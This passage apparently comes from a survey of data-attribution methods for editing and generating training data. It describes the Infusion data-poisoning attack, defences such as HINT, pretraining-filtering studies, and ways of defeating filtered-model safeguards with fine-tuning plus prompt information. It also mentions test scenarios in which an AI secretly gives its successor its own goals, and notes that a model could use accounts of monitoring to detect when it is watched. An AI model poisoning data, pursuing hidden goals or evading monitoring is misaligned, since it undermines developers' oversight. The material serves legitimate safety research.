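For a network with ten million parameters and 32×32 colour images as input, the mixed derivative would have about 30 billion entries. One can avoid writing it out by computing $v=H^{-1}\nabla f$ once, taking the scalar $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\cdot v$, and differentiating that scalar with respect to the pixels.

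A model with one parameter shows how this differs from an ordinary influence score. The model predicts $\theta x$, with loss $\frac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The three training examples $(x,y)$ are $(1,2)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The best fit is $\theta=1$, the average loss has curvature 2, and the mixed derivative for an example is $2\theta x-y$.

| Example edited | Gradient | Mixed derivative | Predicted change in $\theta$ if $x$ falls by 0.1 | Actual change |
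|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |
| $(2,1)$ | 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

The prediction is accurate for small edits and less accurate for large ones. Moving the third example's input from 2 to 1 is predicted to raise $\theta$ to 1.5, but it actually raises it to 1.67.

The two examples at $(1,2)$ influence $\theta$, but small edits to their inputs have almost no effect. Conversely, a fourth example at $(3,3)$ would fit the model perfectly, so its gradient and influence would be zero and removing it would change nothing. But its mixed derivative would be 3, so lowering its input by 0.1 would raise $\theta$ by 0.02. An influence score therefore does not show which examples are most worth editing, although the two methods described next both use such scores to choose them.

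### How far small edits can reach

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested the formula as a data poisoning attack, in which someone edits training data to tamper with a model. The test was demanding because the edits had to produce one particular wrong answer and could change only a few examples.

One experiment used a small network trained on 45,000 photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. Each trial paired a test image with a target class. The researchers used influence scores to choose 100 training images, edited the pixels slightly in the direction that should make the target class more likely, and kept the labels unchanged. They then repeated the last of the ten passes through the training data and checked the model's prediction for the test image.

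The target class became more probable in all 2,000 trials, by 23 percentage points on average. It was the model's top prediction in 37% of trials, up from 10% before the edits. The starting figure was 10% because Rosser and colleagues paired each of 200 test images with all ten classes, including the one the model already predicted. In the 1,800 trials where the target class was not already the top prediction, the edits made it so 547 times, or about 30%.

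Random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. Editing the 100 images with the most negative influence scores worked much better than editing 100 random images or those with the most positive scores. (The paper says that removing the chosen images would make the target more likely, but under its own definition of influence, a negative score means that removal would make the target less likely.) Replacing the 100 images with copies of the test image, labelled as the target class, usually had a larger effect than editing them, but replacing only one had a smaller effect.

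Even for images, the effect weakened as the researchers retrained for longer, up to a full retraining from scratch. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence estimates differ from the results of full retraining. Edits computed for one type of network worked on another only some of the time.

The results for language models were much weaker. One experiment used Caesar ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The edits made a chosen wrong shift more likely, but rarely more likely than the correct one. They mostly strengthened the model's existing tendencies. In this experiment, Rosser and colleagues edited the model's numerical representations of the characters, so the changes do not correspond to any text that could be put in a dataset.

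In another experiment, they edited the words of 100 of the 64,000 children's stories used in the last part of training a model with eight million parameters. The aim was to make the model favour one animal word where it would normally use another. The target word gained more probability than the other animal words, but it overtook them at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. The edits changed around a tenth of each story and were easy to see. The opening of one story changed from "Once upon a time there was" to "Once upon a stern there one".

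Text is hard to edit this way because it can't be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. The smallest possible edit swaps one token for another, which may already be too large a change for the linear prediction to be accurate. Rewriting a whole answer is a larger change, but it at least leaves readable text.

### Adding protective noise

The same derivative can direct repairs if $f$ is the loss on clean validation data and the edits aim to lower it. Van, Carey and Wu (2023), in *HINT*, do this to protect image classifiers trained on data that someone may have poisoned. Their method has four steps:

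1. Train the network for a few passes through the data.
2. Estimate every training image's influence on the loss over 1,000 clean validation images, and select the half with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.
3. Add a small amount of noise to each selected image, in the direction that should lower the validation loss.
4. Continue training on the edited data, recomputing the noise once or twice more.

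The method keeps every image and does not require knowing which are poisoned. To test it, Van and colleagues poisoned a share of the training data with a mixture of four attacks designed to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The table gives test accuracy as a percentage. Adversarial training is a rival defence that also adds noise to training images but does not use influence functions.

| Dataset | Images poisoned | No defence | HINT | Adversarial training |
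|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 93.86 | 93.64 | 91.82 |
| | 60% | 83.51 | 91.94 | 90.00 |
| | 100% | 48.62 | 90.79 | 89.41 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0% | 98.44 | 98.87 | 98.45 |
| | 60% | 96.64 | 96.87 | 96.46 |
| | 100% | 74.62 | 88.92 | 80.60 |

HINT did well under heavy poisoning, where removal would leave no clean training data. It also reduced accuracy only slightly when the data were clean. On CIFAR-10, though, adversarial training recovered nearly as much accuracy, so most of the benefit did not require attribution. HINT's advantage over adversarial training was larger for fully poisoned digits, about eight percentage points, but some of it may come from the 1,000 clean images that HINT uses to compute its noise.

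A second test used attacks designed to change the prediction for one image. The attacks succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a defence, 3 of 20 with HINT, and between 6 and 14 of 20 with the three alternatives. Each attack had only five trials, so the ranking of the defences is uncertain.

Van and colleagues also varied how many images they edited, with 60% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.06% when they edited the most influential quarter of the images and 91.72% when they edited all of them. On the digits, the figures were 97.13% and 96.46%. They credit their selection step for the difference, but noise can harm clean images, so editing fewer images might have helped regardless of which ones they chose. Editing a random quarter would have tested this.

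### Learning how to vary an image

HINT edits existing images. Data augmentation instead creates variants by rotating, cropping or recolouring an image while keeping its label. Developers usually choose the transformations by trial and error. Some earlier methods learned to produce variants on which the classifier has low loss, and others learned to produce variants on which it has high loss. Both can work, so the loss on the variants is a poor guide to whether they will help the classifier with new images.

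Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Augmentation Network via Influence Functions*, use the predicted effect on validation loss instead. They train a second network alongside the classifier in a repeated loop:

1. The augmentation network looks at a training image and chooses the settings of the transformations, such as an angle of rotation.
2. The transformed image $\tilde x$ goes into the classifier with the original label.
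3. An influence function estimates the change in validation loss from training on $\tilde x$ instead of $x$.
4. The augmentation network adjusts its parameters so that its next choices should lower that loss further.

The estimate in the third step comes from the replacement formula, with $f$ as the average validation loss. Lee and colleagues compute it only for the classifier's last layer. Every step from the settings to the estimate is differentiable, so the augmentation network can learn by gradient descent. An earlier approach also used validation loss but had to train a small classifier from scratch for every update of its augmentation rules, which took thousands of hours on graphics processors.

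Lee and colleagues report better generalisation than conventional augmentation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. This comparison tests the whole method, so measuring what influence adds would require training the same augmentation network towards another target, such as the training loss.

The method can only combine transformations that someone has specified in advance, and it assumes that they preserve the label. That assumption holds for rotating a ship but not for turning a 6 upside down, which makes it a 9. Within those limits, the method can treat each image differently, whereas a fixed rule would rotate every image by an angle from the same range.

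### Training a generator on influence scores

A language model can write new examples, and influence can help train it to write more useful ones. In *Montessori-Instruct*, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) use a teacher model to write fine-tuning data for a student model. In most of their experiments, both are Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters.

They start by training the student briefly on 1,000 examples from the teacher. The main loop then has five steps:

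1. The teacher writes about 10,000 further prompts, with an answer to each.
2. For each example, the researchers train the student on it for a single step and measure how much the student's loss on a reference dataset falls.
3. They pair prompts that lowered the loss with prompts that raised it, producing 6,792 preference pairs.
4. They train the teacher on these pairs with DPO, so that it becomes more likely to write the helpful kind of prompt.
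5. The updated teacher writes 10,000 new examples, and the student trains on those.

The second step measures the effect of an example instead of estimating it from gradients and curvature, so it needs no Hessian. The measurement is still local, because the effect of one training step is weak evidence of what the example would do over a whole training run.

Many of the prompts that raised the loss were sensible, such as requests for a 100-word explanation of artificial intelligence and a simple translation into Spanish. The helpful prompts included a request for a public service announcement about recycling. After its training, the teacher generated more requests for original writing or specific examples and fewer for summaries and translations.

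The table compares students trained on 10,000 examples from different sources. The first column gives each student's win rate, as a percentage, against a student trained on data from the unmodified teacher. Another language model judged the comparisons, and the win rates are adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of 10. The middle three rows use one round of the same loop with different ways of scoring the examples.

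| Source of the training data | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified teacher | 50.00% | 6.490 |
| Teacher trained on scores from a language-model judge | 53.42% | 6.731 |
| Teacher trained on the student's training loss | 52.34% | 6.656 |
| Teacher trained on influence | 54.92% | 6.903 |
| Teacher trained on influence, second round | 56.82% | 7.092 |

The controls are unusually informative because they keep the same generator and change only the signal. Influence worked better than both alternatives, but using the judge still produced about 70% of the gain in win rate and nearly 60% of the gain on MT-Bench. Differences on tests of knowledge and reasoning were mostly small. On one set of hard science questions, the student trained on the unmodified teacher's data scored 31.9%, while the student whose teacher had one round of training on influence scored 29.9%.

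Data from GPT-4o, a stronger model that had received no such training, gave a win rate of 54.95%, about the same as one round of the loop with the weaker teacher. The reference dataset also contains answers written by GPT-4, and the main comparisons do not include a student trained directly on that dataset. It is therefore hard to tell how much the method finds better data and how much it passes on information from a stronger model.

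Li and colleagues ran two further tests to find where the gain comes from. In the first, they skipped the teacher's training and gave it the more influential half of the examples to base new ones on. The student won 50.59% of comparisons, barely more than the baseline. In the second, they trained the teacher on the influence of different answers to the same prompt, and the student won 51.59%. Choosing good prompts mattered more than choosing good answers, perhaps because the teacher's prompts vary more than its answers to any one prompt.

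Measuring influence is slow, adding 5.8 seconds per example for an eight-billion-parameter student. The experiments stopped at 10,000 examples, about a tenth of what the researchers consider a production-scale dataset. Using a smaller student to measure influence can reduce the time, and data from a teacher trained on the preferences of a 1.1-billion-parameter student also improved four larger students from different model families.

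### Building new text from influential patterns

Just showing a generator influential examples did little in those experiments, but a related approach worked for a much narrower target. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for training text that helps a model develop induction heads, small components of a language model that continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head makes "B" more likely to follow.

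Chen and colleagues measure the influence of each piece of text on how well one such head works, using only the parameters of that head:

$$-\nabla_{h}f(\theta)^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{h}L(z,\theta),$$

where $h$ marks gradients and curvature restricted to the head. This makes the calculation much smaller, but it misses text that helps the head indirectly by changing other parts of the model.

The most influential texts were highly repetitive, including computer code, mathematical markup, tables of data and meaningless strings of repeated letters. In retraining tests on four models with 14 to 160 million parameters, induction heads developed later when the most influential texts (at most 10% of the data) were skipped and sooner when they were duplicated. Skipping or duplicating random texts had little effect. Reweighting the training data therefore worked well here, unlike in the abstention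 experiments.

To generate new text, Chen and colleagues used three steps:

1. They took the 2,000 texts with the highest influence in the smallest model.
2. They asked a large language model to describe the patterns in these texts in a structured form.
3. They had it write short programs that generate new text with the same patterns, then inserted this text into the training data at the stage when induction heads normally develop.

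The table gives the strength of the induction heads at the end of that stage.

| Model | Ordinary training | With synthetic text | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

All four models used patterns from the smallest one. When the researchers instead trained the 160-million-parameter model with its own patterns, the gain was only 2.6%. A developer could therefore save computation by running attribution on a small model, although it is odd that the larger model's own scores worked less well.

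The baseline is ordinary training, so these figures do not show how much attribution contributed to the synthetic text's effect. A useful control would apply the last two steps to 2,000 random texts. Another would use repetitive text written without the scores, since someone who knows what induction heads do might guess that repetition would help. The retraining tests with real text included random controls, so they are better evidence for the scores.

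The gain may also be in speed. When Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated real texts, the heads eventually reached similar strength in every case. They still developed when training ignored 95% of the texts during part of this stage. Faster development would still save computation, and general language ability and factual knowledge did not measurably decline in the three models the team checked.

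Chen and colleagues found that synthetic text worked better than duplicated real text when they inserted up to 50,000 pieces, but real text worked better at 100,000. They suggest that the synthetic text ran out of variety because it came from a limited set of patterns. This could affect any method that generates many examples from a few influential ones.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is an example and a copy edited just enough to make a different label correct. HINT and augmentation also change the input, but they preserve the label. Counterfactual pairs are meant to show the model which parts of the input determine the answer.

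For example, suppose that every negative film review in a training set describes a tedious horror film during which the reviewer kept checking the time, and every positive one describes a gripping documentary during which the reviewer lost track of time. A classifier cannot tell from these reviews whether the genre matters. One could add this pair:

- Negative: "A tedious horror film. I kept checking my watch."
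- Positive: "A gripping horror film. I lost track of time."

Both reviews are about horror films, so the genre cannot explain why their labels differ.

The effect is easy to calculate for a simple linear model. Let the adjective, the genre and the remark about time each take the value $+1$ in the original positive reviews and $-1$ in the negative ones. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. Its target is $+1$ for positive reviews and $-1$ for negative ones. The table gives the weights that gradient descent reaches with a squared loss when all weights start at zero.

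| Training data | Adjective | Genre | Remark about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| With a counterpart that changes the adjective and the remark | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| With a counterpart that changes only the adjective | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first counterpart makes the model stop using the genre, as intended, and rely on the two features that express an opinion. A single added example is enough because nothing else in the data contradicts it.

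In the last row, the editor changes only one word, so the counterpart reads "A gripping horror film. I kept checking my watch." The model again stops using the genre, but it also stops using the remark, which was a good clue. If a new review says only "I lost track of time", the original model leans towards positive, with a score of 0.33, while this one gives a score of zero. A smaller edit is therefore not always better, because the model learns from the pair to ignore everything the editor left unchanged, even if it is useful.

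Some of the best evidence for giving models such examples comes from real photographs. Jung and colleagues reduced bias in image classifiers by giving more weight to photographs like the desert seagull. Reweighting can't do this if the dataset contains no such photographs, but a counterfactual pair can supply the missing example. However, edited copies differ only where the editor thought to change them, so they lack much of the variation found in natural exceptions. The decline that Chen and colleagues saw with large amounts of synthetic text suggests that a large set of pairs made with the same few edits could have a similar problem.

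Influence scores would not help the editor choose a review to edit here, because the original model fits every training review exactly, which makes all the scores zero. The replacement formula can be used to assess a counterpart once someone has written it, but the editor must suspect that the model relies on genre before writing it.

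## Rewriting and adding pretraining documents compared with filtering

Most experiments that change a language model's pretraining data choose documents by keyword, topic or classifier, without estimating how each document affects the model. They test whether rewriting or adding documents works better than deleting them, but not whether attribution would find better documents to change.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from the web. Developers usually handle unwanted documents at this stage by filtering, which means deleting every document that a rule or classifier flags.

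### Rewriting unsafe web text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with several ways of rewriting unsafe documents. They used two classifiers to score web documents for harm from 0 to 5, and kept the higher of the two scores. They then treated the documents differently according to the score:

- Documents that scored 0 stayed as they were.
- For scores of 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the document to explain its risks while keeping the facts. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
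- For scores of 4 and 5, a language model wrote a dialogue in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. The researchers also had these dialogues turned into articles about ethics, which they call moral education.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this text, then instruction-tuned them on data that included examples of refusal. After this, even a model pretrained on ordinary web text refused nearly all harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

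| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than using all the data, but adding rewritten versions of some of the deleted documents made it safer than either. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe content does not learn how to respond to it. They report only one figure for each mixture, so some of the five-point difference between the first two rows could be due to chance.

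The first three rows give the clearest comparison between deleting and rewriting. The refusal dialogues resemble the test, so the last two rows partly show the benefit of training on similar text. The paper attributes the largest gain to moral education, but moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the rewritten documents and 8.5 for the refusal dialogues. The articles on ethics came from the refusal dialogues, so they might have had a larger effect if the dialogues had not also been in the training data.

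The full method reduced the rate to 8.4% by also keeping unsafe passages and inserting a warning marker into them. During generation, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%. Labelling harmful text without deleting or rewriting it may therefore work well if it starts early enough.

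### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Web text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction villains to research on deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text influences how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

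One of the four models was trained on the unchanged data. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems misbehaving, and the other's described them behaving well when the stakes were high.

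The test contained 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The researchers had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each type per scenario, and generated none for the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any further training.

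| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of new text about well-behaved AI worked much better than filtering out about 9% of the existing text. The documents about misbehaving AI act as a control because they add a similar amount of text about similar situations, so the gain must come from how the AI systems in the documents behave. Combining the filter with the documents about well-behaved AI gave about the same result as those documents alone.

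Tice and colleagues point out that their documents often describe an AI considering a harmful option and deciding against it. The filtered model had seen few examples of an AI facing such a choice, whether it chose well or badly. Their filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed only the unfavourable discussion.

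The documents describe AI systems choosing the right option in the test's own scenarios, so training on them is close to training on the test. Including scenarios without matching documents partly addresses this problem, but the same language model wrote all the questions, and the aligned options may share a recognisable style. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% could mean that it often failed to tell the options apart, rather than that it had learned to prefer misbehaviour.

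The advantage remained after all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On scenarios with matching documents, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI also did better than the unfiltered one, which fits Maini and colleagues' view that exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to train a model out of it.

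A developer may be able to use this method without training a new model from scratch. Researchers added 500 million tokens of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to an existing model during one billion tokens of additional training. After fine-tuning and DPO, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that received about ten times as many synthetic tokens throughout pretraining. The average score on seven tests of general ability was 0.47 with the late addition and 0.45 with documents throughout, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.48 for the filtered one.

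*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea. It describes annotating about 10% of pretraining documents with first-person reflections that express a chosen set of values, then fine-tuning the model to attach this persona to the assistant. The original documents stay in the data, so the model trains on examples of good values applied to many subjects besides AI.

Evidence is mixed on whether the effects of such training last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which they persisted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear after training for reasoning. The second study also found no clear improvement on more realistic chat and agent tasks. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or reasoning training.

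### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The best results for filtering come from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove text related to biological weapons from pretraining data. They did this because once developers release a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, but it is harder to restore knowledge that the model never acquired.

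They used the same model size and token counts as Tice and colleagues, who reused their unfiltered model. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage. The weaker filter was the same for pretraining, but in the final stage it used a classifier to restore documents that the keyword list had flagged by mistake, and it deleted 5.0% of the documents in that stage.

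O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on 868 multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, after discarding questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

| Pretraining data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 33.9% |
| Guessing | 25% |

Filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In another version of the test, where the model scored each answer separately instead of seeing all four options, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the weaker filter, the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 45.7% to 44.7%.

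It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They report that filtering withstood over ten times as much of this training as existing safeguards applied after pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites further work on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced ability in the removed subject more for larger models.

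A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on dangerous topics, prevented this in the experiments. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking in unfiltered models, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same fine-tuning. No combination of the two methods withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put the information in its prompt.

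### Adding false information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false knowledge protects it more than only leaving knowledge out. They had a language model write two corrupted versions of a collection of biology papers. In one, it replaced names, numbers and technical terms with errors that a non-expert would miss. In the other, it scrambled the content thoroughly and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final stage of training.

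The false documents gave little or no protection beyond filtering. On multiple-choice questions, they slightly slowed the models' relearning of the material, but on other tests they were more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents familiarised the models with biological vocabulary, which helped them guess. They also suspect that the false documents contradicted one another, because the language model had corrupted each one separately. If a hundred papers each give a different wrong value for the same quantity, a model has no single wrong answer to learn. An earlier small-scale test by Anthropic taught a model false information, so a set of documents that all support the same false account might work better.

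*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* mentions that models can learn the content of synthetic documents imperfectly when the documents contain negations, which repeat a claim while denying it.

### Rewriting low-quality web text

Developers also filter pretraining data for quality, sometimes discarding up to 99% of the text they collect. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make some of the discarded text useful. They asked a language model with 70 billion parameters to identify the purpose of each web document, reason about how to achieve it, and write an improved version. They then used a classifier to select the best 10% of the rewrites.

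They trained models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 29, 56 and 138 billion tokens respectively, repeating the selected documents up to four times. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy.

| Training data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of original text | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best 20% of original text | 28.2 | 36.3 | – |
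| Best 10% of rewritten text | 27.0 | 31.7 | – |
| Both best 10% selections | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Best 10% from twice as much original text | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

About 82% of the selected rewritten documents came from originals that the quality filter would have discarded. The second row is a control that keeps more of the lower-quality text without rewriting it, which made little difference. Combining original and rewritten text worked better, particularly for the largest model, but rewritten text alone was worse than good original text. For the 3-billion-parameter model, changing the mixture to 60% original and 40% rewritten text raised the score to 37.5.

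The rewriting model was at least ten times larger than the models trained on its output and was allowed to add information, so some of the gain may have come from its own knowledge rather than from the discarded documents. Nguyen and colleagues also tested an existing dataset in which a language model had rewritten medium-quality documents in the style of Wikipedia without adding facts. The two smaller models scored 28.5 and 36.0 when trained on an equal mix of this dataset and the best original text, slightly below their scores with the original text alone.

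The quality of a rewritten document also correlated only weakly with the quality of the original (rank correlation 0.18). This suggests that poor text can be recycled, but it may also mean that some originals contributed little more than a topic. A control with documents written from topics alone would help to separate the two explanations. *RePro* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, using reinforcement learning to train a rewriting model to stay faithful to its sources.

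### Tracing edits to Wikipedia

People outside AI companies can also change pretraining data by editing Wikipedia, which most large training datasets include. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used attribution to trace how 125 such edits affect language models. The edits came from a volunteer group that adds information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians.

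They began with TrackStar, which ranks training documents by how closely their gradients match the gradient for a query. From 31 of the articles, they took 36 sections on animal welfare and paired each with a section on something else, such as company history. They then ranked these 72 sections for a model with eight billion parameters. For questions about animal welfare, the animal welfare sections made up 68% of the five highest-ranked results on average. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

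The second method, MAGIC, works backwards through a whole training run to estimate how the final loss on a query would change without a given document. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 118 of the volunteers' sections and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, using five different orderings of the data. In every run, the ten most influential documents for animal welfare questions were all from the volunteers, compared with four to six of the ten for other questions. When the researchers left out subsets of documents to check the estimates, the predicted and actual effects ranked the subsets in the same order in every run, although each run tested only five subsets.

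Finally, they fine-tuned one model on each set of text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on animal welfare text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on unrelated text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The paper's abstract describes the animal welfare text in this test as held out, but the methods section describes testing the models on the same two sets of text used to train them. Some improvement is expected on text a model has just seen.

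These methods can detect the influence of a few short passages and show which questions those passages affect. They do not show that the volunteers' choice of wording matters, because any text about animal welfare should help a model predict answers about animal welfare more than text about store locations does. A better test would compare models trained on the articles before and after the edits, since the overlap in content would isolate the effect of an edit. Brazilek and colleagues avoided the earlier versions because that overlap would have made the two sets harder to tell apart.

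According to the paper's subtitle, such edits shape the values of language models, but the experiments measure how well models predict text, not how they respond in conversation. The effect looks more like learning facts than adopting values. The edits that ranked highest most consistently contained concrete facts, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Short statements of a politician's position tended to rank lower.

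Brazilek and colleagues, who disclose affiliations with animal welfare organisations, estimate by comparing the sizes of pretraining datasets that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in the largest models. However, they measured the effect using fine-tuning data in which the edits made up half of the documents, whereas the edits would be a minute fraction of any pretraining dataset.

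### Missing knowledge and changed dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering prevents a model from learning precise knowledge, which it can learn only from a small share of documents, but not from developing general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. They tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one pretrained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance.

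The results in *Alignment Pretraining* fit this rule less well. Choosing the aligned option is a disposition, but filtering reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 22% on the scenarios without matching documents. Removing fine-tuning data can also change dispositions. When Rosser and Lee deleted all the risky financial advice, the misaligned responses disappeared.

A better explanation may be that after documents are deleted, the model's behaviour depends on the remaining data. Without the relevant papers, a model has little information for answering an obscure biology question, so it guesses. But other documents still determine how it responds to a harmful request. If most of them show requests being met, the model is likely to comply. In the AI scenarios, the remaining text seems to have made the model more likely to choose the aligned option, so filtering helped.

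Added text can change a model's knowledge as well as its dispositions. Nguyen and colleagues' rewritten documents raised their largest model's score on a broad knowledge test from 32.6% to 44.7%. But added text has failed to remove knowledge in these experiments. In a second attempt, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote compliant answers to harmful requests so that the instructions would not work, then fine-tuned Maini and colleagues' models on them. This gave little protection, because the new answers still complied. They targeted the models' competence and left the tendency to comply in place.

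None of these experiments compared filtering with rewriting on the same dangerous documents and tested both the models' knowledge and how readily they shared it. Maini and colleagues' rewriting deliberately preserves facts, so it would be less suitable for instructions for making a weapon than for material on the history of lynching. Tice and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by adding examples of good behaviour, putting discussions of misbehaving AI into a better context, and filtering only the most harmful material. They note that filtering may still be needed for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use these to detect when it is being monitored.

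## The case for regularising training with attribution scores

Relabelling, rewriting and adding examples all change the training data. Attribution-guided regularisation leaves the data unchanged and can instead penalise the model for relying on an irrelevant feature. This suits data in which every label is correct but the feature correlates with the label, as gender can with age in photographs.

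### Penalising the wrong kind of influence

Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, deliberately built a training set in which an added word usually predicted the label. They took 1,500 sentences and cut half of them to about 15 words and half to about 25. They put "Negative." in front of 90% of the short sentences and "Positive." in front of 90% of the long ones, and gave the rest the opposite word. In the test data, the added word was unrelated to length. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to tell short sentences from long ones.

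Attribution can reveal whether the model relies on the added word. If the probe is a long sentence beginning with "Positive." and the model has learned only about length, other long sentences should help it classify the probe equally, whatever their first word. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the sentences that began with the same word as the probe helped more. For a typical probe, their average influence was 0.15 higher on a scale from −1 to 1.

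Influence tuning turns this gap into a penalty:

1. Pick a probe $z$ at random from the training data.
2. Draw three to five training examples with the same label and the same irrelevant attribute as the probe (group A), and as many with the same label but a different attribute (group B).
3. Compute the influence $\mathcal I$ of each example on the probe, as the cosine similarity between their two loss gradients. Here, a positive score means that the example helps.
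4. Average the scores in each group and penalise the squared difference.
5. Repeat this for 50 to 100 probes, go back to ordinary training for a while, and then start again.

With $k$ examples in each group, the penalty is

$$\mathcal J=\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathcal I(A_i,z)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathcal I(B_i,z)\Big)^2.$$

Lowering this penalty by gradient descent requires second derivatives. The scores are made of gradients, so the training procedure has to know how those gradients would change if the parameters moved. For a plain dot product between the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ of two examples,

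$$\nabla_\theta(g_1\cdot g_2)=H_1g_2+H_2g_1,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the second derivatives of the two examples' losses. Cosine similarity adds two further terms, which account for changes in the lengths of the gradients. Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without writing out the matrix, so this is affordable for a model like BERT. A full influence function would be much harder to penalise, since it contains an inverse Hessian and differentiating that would require third derivatives.

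Han and Tsvetkov also tested embedding tuning, a version that takes less compute because it calculates the scores from only the final-layer weights for the correct label. The gradient for those weights is $(p-1)h$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $h$ is the model's final representation of the sentence. Since $p-1$ is negative for both examples, it cancels out, and the influence score becomes the cosine similarity between the two representations. The penalty then needs only first derivatives.

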